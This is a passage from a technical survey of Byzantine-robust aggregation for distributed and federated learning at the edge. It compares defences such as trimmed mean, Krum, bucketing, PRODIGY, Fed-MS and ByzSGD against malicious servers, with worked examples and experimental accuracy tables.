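*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by comparing random slices of the gradients. The coordinator selects the servers whose slices are most similar to the same slice of a reference gradient. It repeats this with several slices and averages the gradients of the servers that it selected every time. The reference can come from an existing robust rule, but then the coordinator has to run that rule first.

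### Guessing the number of bad servers

Trimmed mean, Krum and FABA all require the coordinator to choose b, the assumed number of bad servers, without knowing the true number f. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) worked out how a wrong guess harms training.

If b is too low, there may be no limit to the damage. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end can't cope with four enormous ones, because one of them stays in the average. If b is too high, the damage is limited but grows with b. The squared error of the result, in the worst case and as a multiple of the honest gradients' variance, is at least

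b/(n − f − b)

With 16 servers, four of them bad, this is 0.5 if the coordinator guesses correctly and 1.4 if it assumes seven.

Another experiment used 16 servers and a trimmed mean to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Four servers sent random noise in some runs and none did in others. The table gives the model's accuracy when servers held similar data and when their data differed greatly. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

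| Bad servers assumed | Similar data, none bad | Similar data, four bad | Very unequal data, none bad | Very unequal data, four bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 10.0% | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 25.7% | 51.9% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

When the servers had similar data, assuming three too many bad servers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while assuming one too few ruined the model. A coordinator that hands out the data itself should therefore overestimate the number of bad servers. The choice is harder when the data is very unequal, because assuming seven bad servers when there were none then lowered accuracy by 22 points.

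The fifteen-server job from the admission example uses assigned data, so its honest gradients should be similar. Setting b to 5 would protect the job if either the hosting company or the university turned hostile. Setting b to 7, the highest value possible, would also protect it if either of them worked with the unnamed account, which has two servers. If everyone is honest, raising b from 5 to 7 increases b/(n − f − b) from 0.5 to 0.875. This increase has little effect when the variance it multiplies is small.

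Xia and colleagues suggest starting FABA with a low assumed share of bad servers and raising it if more servers appear to be bad. This is risky because, if the coordinator uses plain averaging or deletes too few gradients, bad servers can overwrite the model in a single round, before the coordinator reacts. Xia and colleagues also mention fixing the share at one half. FABA's limit still holds in that case as long as fewer than half the servers are bad, but the coordinator discards half the gradients in every round.

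*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* treats the assumed share of bad servers as a choice about how hard to make an attack. For jobs likely to have very few bad servers, it suggests assuming a share of 5% to 10%, which gives some protection and hardly slows training. This makes sense for a thousand servers with a thousand owners. But in a small job, one owner may hold a third of the servers, and an assumed share of 10% would offer no protection against that owner.

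### The cost when nobody attacks

A robust rule can reduce accuracy even when every server is honest. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that a rule's worst-case error when every server is honest grows with the number of bad servers it can tolerate.

An honest server can look like an outlier. Suppose nine servers with daytime pictures each send a gradient of 0.5, and a tenth, with night-time pictures, sends 5.5. The average is 1.0, which reflects all the pictures, but if the coordinator uses the median, 0.5, the model learns nothing from the night-time ones. The coordinator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the tenth server is lying or has unusual data.

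For some weak attacks, the plain average is the better choice. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* considers servers that compute their gradients correctly from falsely labelled examples. It proves that if the servers' data differ enough, the plain average gives a smaller error than leading robust rules. False labels can distort a gradient only by a limited amount, while a robust rule may discard a lot of information from honest servers. A coordinator could rely on this result only if it were sure that servers couldn't send arbitrary numbers, for example because attestation worked. Even then, a single flipped exponent bit could still ruin the plain average.

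### Newer rules from 2025 and 2026

Recent rules are designed to remove bad gradients completely while keeping more of the honest ones. Wang and colleagues start from a weakness in centred clipping, an established rule that moves an estimate towards every gradient but limits each pull to a length τ. A distant bad gradient still pulls with full strength τ, so several on the same side shift the result. In a demonstration with ten honest points and nine bad ones, the estimate from an equivalent rule drifted away from the honest average even when it started there.

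Their own rule uses a truncated-quadratic loss. For nearby gradients, this loss is proportional to the squared distance from the estimate, as it is for a plain average. Beyond τ, it stays constant, so distant gradients have no pull at all. The coordinator proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with an estimate of the combined gradient.
2. It keeps only the gradients within τ of the estimate.
3. It moves the estimate towards the ones it kept.
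4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, ten times in the experiments.

This resembles VBOR, but the coordinator calculates τ from medians. One enormous value hardly changes a median, so a decoy is much less useful.

The researchers trained a digit classifier on moderately unequal data with 20 servers, six of which sent wrong gradients. They tested six attacks, including one that keeps the wrong gradients within the normal variation among honest ones.

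| Rule | Accuracy under the hidden attack | Lowest accuracy under any of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Median | 92.7% | 86.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.8% | 75.4% |
| Krum | 92.3% | 50.3% |
| Equivalent of centred clipping | 95.1% | 9.8% |
| Geometric median | 92.3% | 9.6% |

No attack in the test defeated the new rule, which is its main strength, but the older clipping approach did better against the hidden attack. The researchers also made the gradients in one of the six attacks longer than honest ones, which favours a rule that ignores distant gradients. The coordinator must still assume a number of bad servers to calculate τ. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule remains robust if the coordinator assumes the maximum, just under half of the servers, although the possible error grows.

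*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani et al., 2025) lets the coordinator learn how much weight to give each server. In every round, the coordinator combines the servers' gradients using the current weights and sends the resulting trial model to the servers. Each server replies with the trial model's error and a new gradient. The coordinator raises a server's weight if its first gradient points in the same direction as the new gradients, and lowers the weight if its reported error is high. It then sets the smallest weights to zero, caps the others and makes the real update.

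The cap on each server's weight stops a bad server from gaining most of the influence by reporting a falsely low error. With ten servers, three of them possibly bad, the coordinator would keep seven. A cap of one seventh forces equal weights, while a cap of one fifth lets the coordinator give more weight to a server with rare but useful data.

The method needs two message exchanges per round, which is a drawback on slow edge links. Parsa and colleagues argue that it learns faster, so the total number of exchanges may be only slightly higher than with other methods, or even lower. They designed it for a moderate number of long-term participants, such as hospitals and banks, so it would suit named operators better than unknown ones who come and go.

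Zuo and colleagues' method, H+, can improve an older rule by using that rule's result as the reference gradient. In a test with 50 servers on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, 40% of the servers reversed their gradients. The geometric median alone reached 0.3% accuracy, and H+ with the geometric median reached 53%. H+ sometimes added nothing when the older rule already worked well. When a fifth of the servers sent noise, the median alone reached 68.3% on CIFAR-10, against 68.0% with H+. These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so accuracy could have collapsed later.

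### What a small trusted dataset adds

No rule that uses only the gradients can work if half or more of the servers are bad. If ten servers send 1.0 and ten send −1.0, the coordinator cannot tell from these numbers which group is honest. It needs other evidence, such as a gradient that it computes itself on data it trusts.

A coordinator that assigns the training data already has examples it can use to compute a reference gradient, and computing one takes about as much work as one server does. In federated learning, the coordinator has to collect examples separately. Chen, Zhang and Huang point out that examples similar to those on the servers may raise privacy concerns.

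Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, tested how good the trusted data has to be. They gave the coordinator only 900 examples, which differed noticeably from the servers' data. For a handwritten-character task, they generated the examples from a computer font. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from another collection, which had no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten categories. A model trained on these examples alone reached only about 22% accuracy on either task.

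In each round, the coordinator scores every update Δ, which here means the change a server proposes to the model:

score = −Δ·g₀ − ρ‖Δ‖²

Here g₀ is the gradient on the coordinator's own examples and ρ is a small positive number. The first term is high if the update would reduce the error on those examples, and the second penalises very large updates. Suppose a model has one parameter, g₀ is 1 and ρ is 0.1. An honest update of −0.1 scores 0.099, and the reversed update of 0.1 scores −0.101. An update of −20 has the right direction but is much too large, and scores −20.

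The coordinator drops the lowest-scoring half of the updates, takes the geometric median of the rest and limits its size. It then trains the resulting model for a few steps on its own 900 examples. In the experiments, the malicious servers either reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels.

| Task and malicious share | Geometric median only | With filter | With filter and training on trusted data |
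|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, none | 85.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Characters, 30% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 83.3% |
| Characters, 60% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 61.4% | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 44.6% |

The full method kept the models usable even when most servers were malicious, but the models scored 1.5 to 3.6 points lower when nobody attacked. The filter alone made results worse when 30% of servers were malicious, probably because it removed honest updates that the geometric median could have used. Filtering and training on the trusted data worked only when used together.

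These experiments drew 20 servers at random for each round from a pool of 450 or 1,000. Even when only 30% of the pool is malicious, at least half of the servers drawn will be malicious in about one round in twenty, leaving the coordinator without an honest majority for that round. Mai and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee, and their attackers did not try to imitate updates that would score well.

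H+ can also use a trusted gradient as its reference. With 90% of the servers reversing their gradients, it reached 42.7% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 32.8% and 25.5% for two older methods that also use trusted data. In these tests, the coordinator kept exactly as many servers as were honest, a number that is normally unknown. H+ still beat the older methods when the coordinator kept slightly too many or too few. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the trusted data alone, so it is unclear how much the few honest servers contributed.

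Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, combine the two sources of information more selectively. The coordinator finds the directions in which the servers' gradients disagree most and removes the gradients that are most extreme in those directions. Its own gradient is noisy because it comes from a small trusted dataset, so it uses that gradient only for the directions that remain in dispute and the servers' average for all the others.

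The error of this method provably doesn't grow with the number of parameters, unlike that of many earlier rules, but the proof requires the number of servers to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need on the order of a million servers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a typical edge job.

Trusted data also offers little protection against a backdoor, because the coordinator's examples are unlikely to include the inputs that the attacker has chosen.

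## Adapting the defences to unequal data, late servers and poor links

Robust aggregation rules work best when honest servers hold similar data, reply on time and have reliable connections. Edge servers are in different places and often use slow wireless links, so a coordinator can rarely count on these conditions. Without them, honest updates look more suspicious and bad ones are harder to spot.

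### When an honest server looks like an attacker

In a project that classifies birds, one server may hold mostly photos of gulls, while another has photos of the same species as its neighbours, but taken in fog. Dang and colleagues warn that when such differences are severe, honest updates may already look like outliers.

Suppose twelve honest servers train the classifier and only one has pictures of owls. For a parameter that matters only for owls, that server sends a gradient of −12 and the other eleven send 0. The plain average is −1, so the parameter rises and the model starts to recognise owls. The median, Krum and the trimmed mean all give 0, so the parameter never moves. Larger batches don't help, because the other servers have no owl pictures to sample.

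The coordinator can't tell this server from an attacker, as with the server that had night-time pictures. Any rule that ignores a lone attacker in this position also ignores this server's data on owls.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* measured how much accuracy the defences lose on unequal data, using 20 honest servers and a set of handwritten digits in which each digit was rarer than the one before. The model reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging, but only 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with the geometric median and 80.4% with the coordinate-wise median, because with these three rules it learned only the most common digits. When the servers had similar data, all these rules gave at least 97.7%.

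The same paper describes a mimic attack, in which every bad server copies the gradient of one honest server. The coordinator can't reject the copies as wrong because they are genuine gradients, but they give that server's data far too much influence. With five bad servers among 25 and unequal data, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, compared with 92.7% with the plain average.

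### How much accuracy unequal data must cost

No rule can remove this problem completely. Suppose five servers are training one parameter, and each server's error grows with the squared distance from the value that best fits its data. That value is 10 for server 1 and 0 for the other four. The best value for the four honest servers is 2.5 if server 5 is bad, but 0 if server 1 is bad. The coordinator receives the same gradients in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them.

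Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this argument into a general limit. They describe unequal data with two numbers, G and B. If g is the average of the honest gradients, then

average squared distance of honest gradients from g ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

G covers differences that remain even when training has reached the best model for the honest servers as a group. B covers differences that grow with the length of g. If f of the n servers are bad, no method that relies only on the servers' messages can guarantee a useful result unless

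f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is therefore one half when B is 0, but one third when B is 1 and one sixth when B is 2. Below the breakdown point, the worst-case error is still at least

(1/8μ) × G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. With 20 servers and B equal to 0, raising the number of bad servers from four to six increases the last factor from 0.33 to 0.75. With B equal to 1, it increases from 0.5 to 3, and a seventh bad server removes the guarantee.

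These are worst cases, and training can go better in practice. Allouah and colleagues successfully trained a simple regression model with seven honest servers and three bad ones, although each honest server had only one example. But a coordinator usually can't measure B, because it can't identify the honest gradients. With private data, it should leave a wide margin below one half.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

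One remedy is to blend the updates before applying a robust rule, so that honest ones resemble one another more. In bucketing, the coordinator:

1. shuffles the updates at random
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each
3. averages the updates in each bucket
4. applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages

Suppose four of the twelve bird servers now have owls and each sends −3, while the other eight send 0. The average is −1, but the median is still 0. If the coordinator shuffles the servers into buckets of three and averages each bucket, the median of the four averages is −1 in 93% of shuffles and −0.5 in the rest, so the model learns about owls.

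Bucketing cuts the variance between honest updates by a factor of s, but one bad update can spoil a whole bucket. If two of the servers without owls turn bad and send 100, they land in different buckets in 82% of shuffles. Two of the four buckets are then bad, and the median is about 16 instead of the honest average of −1.2. The bucketing paper therefore sets s according to the expected corrupted share, which here gives at most two updates per bucket.

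Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this multiplication. If the coordinator assumes that b of the n servers are bad, it:

1. measures the distance between every pair of updates
2. finds the n − b updates nearest to each update, counting the update itself
3. replaces each update with the average of that group
4. applies a robust rule to the n mixed updates

If two servers send 100 and b is 2, the ten updates nearest to each honest server's update are the ten honest ones. Each honest update becomes −1.2, each bad one becomes 19.4, and the median is −1.2.

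*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between updates in every round, even without bad servers, because an unlucky shuffle may put similar updates together. In its experiments, nearest-neighbour mixing consistently estimated the average of the honest servers' updates more accurately than bucketing did. However, nearest-neighbour mixing needs more computation, since the number of distances to calculate grows with the square of the number of servers.

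Neither method helps when only one server has pictures of owls. In the original example, that server's value of −12 affects only one of the four buckets, and the other eleven servers have enough neighbours without it. The coordinator needs either more servers with owl pictures or its own trusted set of them.

### Results on unequal data since 2021

In 2020, Xia and colleagues left private, unequal data to later work. *ToFi* (Xia, Tao and Li, 2021) addresses this by giving the coordinator 500 reference examples. The coordinator tests each worker's model on them and drops any model whose error is more than about 0.22 standard deviations above the average. It then drops models whose change differs too much from the previous round's update, and averages the rest, giving more weight to those with lower error.

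ToFi kept working when five of eight workers sent random noise, while Krum, the geometric median and FABA failed. It also did best when the coordinator drew 10 workers per round from a pool of 100, 30 of them bad. With that pool, at least half of the drawn workers are bad in about 14% of rounds.

The reference examples came from the same collection as the test examples, so they represented the task unusually well. Like VBOR, ToFi is also vulnerable to decoys. Suppose six honest models each have an error of 1 and two bad models have errors of 10 and 1,000. The average is 127, so the model with an error of 10 passes the first filter and gets almost the same weight as an honest one. Only the filter that compares updates with the previous round could stop it.

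In *FedAegis*, Zhou, Li and colleagues used the layout of an edge network instead of reference data. Each edge server takes the median of the models from nearby devices, and a central server averages the edge servers' results. During training, devices give more weight to examples the model gets wrong, up to ten times as much as to easy ones. This is a form of distributionally robust training, which aims for good performance even if the mix of data shifts towards the hardest cases.

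In the digit experiment, 600 devices reported to 20 edge servers. Each device had 100 examples of only two digits, and 10% of the devices were bad. When the bad devices sent random noise, the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.97 out of 1 on its worst digit, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary median. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the worst category scored 0.18, even though only 1% of the devices were bad. That score fell to 0.02 when all the devices under each edge server had the same two categories. The design also assumes that every edge server is honest, which a coordinator can't assume about strangers' machines.

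*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) is based on the observation that colluding servers often send suspiciously similar updates. It multiplies two scores for each update. The proximity score is high if the update lies near many others, but it ignores the nearest ones, which may come from accomplices. The dissimilarity score measures how much the update differs from its closest neighbours, so a group that sends identical updates scores zero. The coordinator drops the b updates with the lowest combined scores and weights the rest by their scores.

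The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten servers, three of them bad, and very unequal data. In the hidden attack, bad servers stay within the normal variation among honest ones.

| Rule | No attack | Hidden attack | Reversed gradients | Lowest under any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.3% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Mixing, then median | 77.1% | 11.7% | 67.8% | 11.7% |
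| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 77.0% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 10.3% |
| Mixing, then geometric median | 76.7% | 21.0% | 69.4% | 21.0% |
| PRODIGY | 74.7% | 66.1% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing gave almost no protection against the hidden attack. When the servers held similar data and training used momentum, the same rules, combined with this mixing, kept about 80% accuracy under every attack. On handwriting from different people, with 30 bad servers out of 100, PRODIGY's accuracy never fell below 79%.

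PRODIGY is vulnerable to reversed gradients because, when data differ greatly, a reversed gradient can lie closer to an honest one than another honest gradient does. With momentum added, PRODIGY reached only 46.7% under this attack, while the plain average reached 64.0%. Ergisi and colleagues offer no proof of robustness and didn't test the mimic attack. If three bad servers used it to copy the only server with owl data, all four would have identical neighbours and a dissimilarity score of zero, so the coordinator would discard the honest server's gradient along with the copies.

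### Late and missing servers

If the coordinator waits for every server, any one of them can stall the job by not replying. Many coordinators therefore continue once enough replies have arrived, but this can change the share of replies that are corrupted.

Suppose 6 of 20 servers (30%) are bad and the coordinator continues after 12 replies. The bad servers can reply before the honest ones because they can send invented numbers instead of computing gradients. If they always do, they supply 6 of the 12 gradients, or 50%, and no rule that uses only gradients can give a guarantee. The table uses FABA's limit from the previous section to show how waiting longer helps. The limit is a multiple of ε, the greatest distance of an honest gradient from the honest average.

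| Replies the coordinator waits for | Largest corrupted share | FABA's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | None |
| 13 | 46% | 13ε |
| 14 | 43% | 7ε |
| 16 | 38% | 4ε |
| 20 | 30% | 2.5ε |

The coordinator can't wait for more than 14 replies, because the six bad servers may never answer. In general, it must wait for more than 2f replies but no more than n − f, which is possible only if fewer than a third of the servers are bad. Unequal data raises the minimum. If B is 1, the coordinator needs more than 18 replies for any guarantee, but it can count on only 14.

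The coordinator should keep b at six. If it instead assumed that 30% of the 14 replies were bad, it would remove four or five gradients and leave at least one bad one in. A time limit prevents stalling, but it can repeatedly exclude an honest server with a slow rural link, and that server may be the one with the owl data.

*dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) lets the coordinator stop waiting once k gradients have passed a test. In the first round, it waits for every server, takes the median of their gradients, and records how closely that median matches a gradient computed from its own trusted examples. In later rounds, it accepts a gradient only if it matches the trusted gradient at least as closely as the median did. If fewer than k pass, it waits for all the servers and averages the gradients it accepted.

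The simulation had 25 workers, 35% of them bad and much faster than the rest, with k set to 8. A round took 3.79 seconds on average, compared with 7.62 when the coordinator waited for every worker. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91% under both attacks tested. Competing rules reached at most 93% under one attack and 47% under the other.

All the workers had similar data, and a server with unusual data might fail the test every time. The attackers also didn't tailor their gradients to the filter. With at least eight bad workers and eight places, fast attackers who stayed just inside the threshold could fill every place, and only the filter would limit the damage.

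In asynchronous methods, the coordinator updates the model whenever a gradient arrives, without waiting for other servers, so it has no group of gradients from which to take a median. Yan and colleagues describe two alternatives. Kardam checks that each gradient differs from past ones by a plausible amount, and it tolerates up to a third of the workers being bad. Zeno++ accepts a gradient if it would reduce the error on the coordinator's own examples by at least a set amount, but somebody has to choose that amount by hand.

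Fast servers also gain influence in asynchronous training. If the six bad servers each send five updates in the time an honest one sends one, they supply 30 of every 44 updates, or 68%. The coordinator should therefore limit how many updates it accepts from each server. It should also number the rounds and reject updates computed from old parameters, which stops attackers from resending old gradients.

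### Rare large values in sensor data

Sensors sometimes produce values far larger than usual. Data are heavy-tailed if such values are rare but too large to ignore. These values weaken distance tests because an honest server that draws one looks like an attacker, and any threshold wide enough to keep that server also lets real attackers through.

Suppose one example in 10,000 gives a gradient of 1,000 and all the others give 1, so the true average is about 1.1. Each server uses a batch of 100 examples. Most servers send 1.0, but a server that draws the rare example sends 10.99. If one server in ten does so, the greatest distance from the honest average is about 9. With a fifth of the servers bad, FABA's limit would be 15, far more than the true average gradient.

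Tao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge*, have each device tame large values before it averages its examples. The device divides each example's gradient by a scale s and applies this function to the result, x:

- φ(x) = x − x³/6 if x is between −√2 and √2
- φ(x) = 0.943 if x is larger, and −0.943 if it is smaller

Each server averages the results and multiplies the average by s. If s is 10, an ordinary gradient of 1 stays almost unchanged, while a gradient of 1,000 becomes 9.4. The server that drew the rare example now sends 1.08 instead of 10.99. The full method also smooths the function. The coordinator then combines the servers' gradients with a trimmed mean.

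If m devices each have n examples and the model has d parameters, the error is at most proportional, apart from logarithms, to

d² × (α²/n + 1/(mn))

The dependence on α, n and m is the best possible. Adding devices shrinks only the second term, so when a fixed share of devices is bad, reducing the rest of the error requires more data on each honest device. The factor d² makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for a model with a million parameters. The proof also assumes that all devices draw from the same kind of data, so it doesn't cover the lone server with owls.

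To save bandwidth, Tao and colleagues also offer a version in which devices compress their gradients. The coordinator then trims whole gradients by length instead of trimming each parameter separately. Compression adds (1 − δ)/n inside the brackets, where δ is 1 for no compression and smaller for heavier compression.

### When radio signals add up in the air

Wireless devices normally take turns sending their updates, so a round takes longer with more devices. In over-the-air aggregation, they all transmit at once on the same frequency. The radio waves add together, and the coordinator receives the total in a single transmission.

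The coordinator receives only the sum of the updates. If ten devices produce a total of 8, each may have sent 0.8, or nine may have sent 1.0 and one −1.0. The coordinator can't sort the values, measure distances or drop an outlier, so none of the usual robust rules works. Encrypted aggregation also hides the individual updates, to protect privacy, and so has the same problem.

*BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes "best effort voting", in which every honest device transmits at full power. Under the usual scheme, channel inversion, devices with good connections lower their power so that all signals arrive equally strong. Attackers ignore this and transmit at full power, which drowns out the honest devices.

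If all devices have the same maximum power and similar connections, best effort voting withstands attackers that make up less than half of the devices. Channel inversion with U devices meets the paper's convergence condition when there are fewer than 2U/(2 + √(πU)) attackers, or about 10 in 100. The paper's printed simplification gives about 5 because it drops a factor of two. In a simulation with ten devices, four attackers made training with channel inversion fail, while best effort voting still worked, though more slowly. Without attackers, best effort voting lowered accuracy by 2%.

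The limit on transmitting power restricts each device's influence, as clipping does in other defences, but a device's owner can easily break it. With nine honest devices and equally good connections, an attacker transmitting with more than 81 times the power of each honest device could outweigh them all, because signal strength grows with the square root of power. An attacker close to the receiver needs less power. Fan and colleagues also assume that the devices have similar data and are perfectly synchronised.

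As a compromise, a coordinator could let small groups of devices transmit in turn and take the median of the group totals. This amounts to bucketing by radio, so one bad device could spoil its whole group's total.

### Noisy links without a central server

*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the updates separate, so receivers can inspect them, but assumes that every transmission adds random noise to the model. Its 100 devices form a ring with no coordinator. Each device in turn combines models from the 66 devices before it, trains the result and sends it on. Noise builds up as models travel around the ring and gets worse as the learning rate falls.

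Noise also helps some attackers. A bad device that sends the average of the honest models, with one parameter badly altered, has less noise than any honest device. A test based on error therefore tends to prefer it. Each FedSharp device responds as follows:

1. It compares every model with the median and rejects any whose difference is concentrated in one parameter.
2. It tests the remaining models on its own data and keeps the 33 with the lowest error.
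3. It averages them, which can reduce the noise variance by a factor of up to 33.
4. It trains with a penalty that makes the model less sensitive to noise.
5. It limits how far training moves the model from the average, so that its own unusual data don't pull the model too far.

With 33 bad devices, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, while an earlier method that keeps only one model reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp's models were still poor, at 32.8% to 48.8%, but better than the earlier method's 10.0% to 30.5%. On unequal data with the single-parameter attack, FedSharp reached 33.0% in a single run, only slightly above the 31.6% from a version of the earlier method in which devices share some data. Receiving 66 models per round would also strain a slow connection.

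### Matching the defence to the condition

| Edge condition | What the coordinator should change |
|---|---|
| Moderately unequal data | Use nearest-neighbour mixing before the median or trimmed mean, and plan for a breakdown point below one half |
| Very unequal data with possible collusion | Test PRODIGY against both hidden and reversed gradients, and add trusted examples if possible |
| Only one server has a rare class | Recruit more owners with that class, or collect trusted examples of it |
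| Late or missing servers | Wait for more than 2f replies, and keep b at the full number of suspected bad servers |
| Asynchronous training | Limit updates per server, reject old ones and test the rest on trusted examples |
| Heavy-tailed sensor data | Have devices limit each example's gradient before averaging, then use a trimmed mean |
| Over-the-air aggregation | Have devices send separately if owners could be hostile; otherwise use full power for all |
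| Noisy links with separate updates | Screen the updates, then average many of them instead of choosing one |

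## When the edge servers themselves do the averaging

Almost every defence so far needs a trustworthy machine to run it. In hierarchical training, that machine is often somebody else's edge server. Installing a median or trimmed mean there gives no protection if the owner is malicious, because the owner can remove it.

A bad edge server can replace its devices' work with a model of its own. It also controls what the devices receive, so it can send them a false model to train on or send each device a different one.

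Even if the central server rejects everything a bad edge server sends, the project loses the data from every device beneath that server. If those are the only devices with pictures of owls, the model never learns to recognise owls. Attestation offers little protection if the edge server's owner has a reason to cheat and can open its case. The coordinator therefore needs methods that still work when some of the edge servers are bad.

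### How layers change the arithmetic

Suppose 25 devices train a model and the central server takes the median of their updates. An attacker needs 13 devices to control the result. If the devices are instead split into five groups of five, each group's edge server takes the median of its devices' updates, and the central server takes the median of those five results. The attacker then needs only nine devices, three in each of three groups.

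The share an attacker needs has fallen from 52% to 36%. With many large groups it approaches a quarter, and another layer of medians would lower it towards an eighth.

If nine bad devices join groups at random, they control three groups in only about one case in 200. But devices often connect to a nearby edge server, so an attacker may be able to choose which groups the bad devices join by choosing where to put them.

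Each bad edge server saves the attacker three devices:

| Bad edge servers | Bad devices also needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 |

With three bad edge servers, all 25 devices can be honest and the attacker still controls the model.

Suppose every machine has a 10% chance of being bad, independently of the others. Without groups, the chance that at least 13 of the 25 devices are bad is about one in six million. With groups and honest edge servers, the chance of losing three groups is about six in a million. If each edge server also has a 10% chance of being bad, that chance rises to 1.1%. Nearly all the risk then comes from the five edge servers, and an owner of three of them controls a majority of the group averages without owning any devices. The coordinator should therefore apply its ownership cap to the edge servers separately.

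These figures apply when the edge servers and the central server all take medians. If the edge servers take plain averages instead, one bad device can spoil its whole group's result, so three bad devices in different groups are enough to corrupt the model. If the central server also takes a plain average, a single bad device or edge server can overwrite the model.

One advantage of averaging in layers is that it leaves attackers less normal variation to hide in. The average of 25 honest updates has only a fifth of the scatter of a single update, so a false average must be closer to the honest ones to escape detection. But averaging reduces only random scatter. If each edge server covers a region with its own kind of data, the differences between regions remain however many devices each server averages.

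### Getting the model from several servers

One remedy is to stop devices from depending on a single edge server. In 2024, Qi, Ma and colleagues, in *Fed-MS*, proposed a method in which several edge servers do the same job and no central server sits above them. Each round has four steps:

1. Each device trains the model for a few steps on its own data.
2. It picks one edge server at random and uploads its model there.
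3. Each edge server averages the models it has received and sends the result to every device.
4. Each device takes a trimmed mean of the models from all the servers and starts the next round from that.

The robust rule now runs on the devices, so a bad edge server can't switch it off. The method also tolerates a server that sends different models to different devices, because each device does its own filtering.

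Uploading to one random server reduces only upload traffic. With 50 devices and ten servers, there are 50 uploads per round, the same as in ordinary training with one server, whereas uploading to every server would take 500. Each device still downloads ten models, so the total is 550 transfers per round, compared with 100 in ordinary training.

Qi and colleagues simulated this arrangement of 50 devices and ten servers, two of them bad, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The bad servers used four attacks:

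- adding noise to the true average
- replacing it with random numbers between −10 and 10
- partly reversing the latest change to the model
- sending the average from two rounds earlier

When devices trimmed two models from each end, accuracy under these attacks reached 73% to 76%. The "at least 76%" in the paper's abstract is the top of this range. When devices trimmed only one from each end, a false value could stay in the average, and accuracy under the random and reversing attacks was between 8% and 20%. Plain averaging did equally badly, and guessing would give 10%.

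The method also held up under other conditions. With three bad servers adding noise, it kept about 75% accuracy, while plain averaging fell to 25%. With two bad servers and a mix of pictures that varied more between devices, its accuracy was about 70%, eight points lower than when all devices had nearly the same mix.

The paper also derives a limit on the error that the bad servers add. With P servers, B of them bad, it is proportional to

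4P/(P − 2B)²

For ten servers, this is 1.1 when two are bad, 2.5 when three are bad and 10 when four are bad, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the bad servers approach half. Random uploading adds a smaller term, 0.33 on the same scale for 50 devices. Both errors shrink as the learning rate falls. The proof assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it, which isn't true of neural networks.

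The method only works if devices know how many servers are bad and the bad ones are a minority. The experiment ran on one computer, so it didn't test slow or broken connections. Random choice would leave at least one of the ten servers with no uploads to average in about one round in twenty, and anyone implementing the method has to decide what that server should send.

The most serious limit is that every device must be honest. The edge servers take plain averages, so a device that uploads enormous numbers ruins the average of whichever server it picks and in effect makes that server bad for the round. If two servers are already bad and devices trim two models from each end, a single bad device can help get a false model past the filter in about 80% of rounds. Qi and colleagues leave the combination of bad devices and bad servers to future work.

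### Copying the parameter server

In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues tackled distributed training in which neither the workers nor the parameter servers can be trusted. They presented it as a problem for organisations such as hospitals and banks that want to train a model across their branches. Their work came before the paper that Qi and colleagues describe as the first on federated learning with Byzantine parameter servers.

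Their method, ByzSGD, runs several copies of the parameter server. Keeping such copies identical traditionally means making them agree on the exact order of all updates. That takes many extra messages, each of which may contain hundreds of megabytes of parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training doesn't need identical copies, as long as they don't drift too far apart.

All honest servers start with the same random parameters. Training then proceeds as follows:

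1. Every server sends its parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the models that arrive and computes a gradient from it.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server combines the gradients with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the model.
5. Every so often, the servers also exchange models, and each replaces its own copy with the median.

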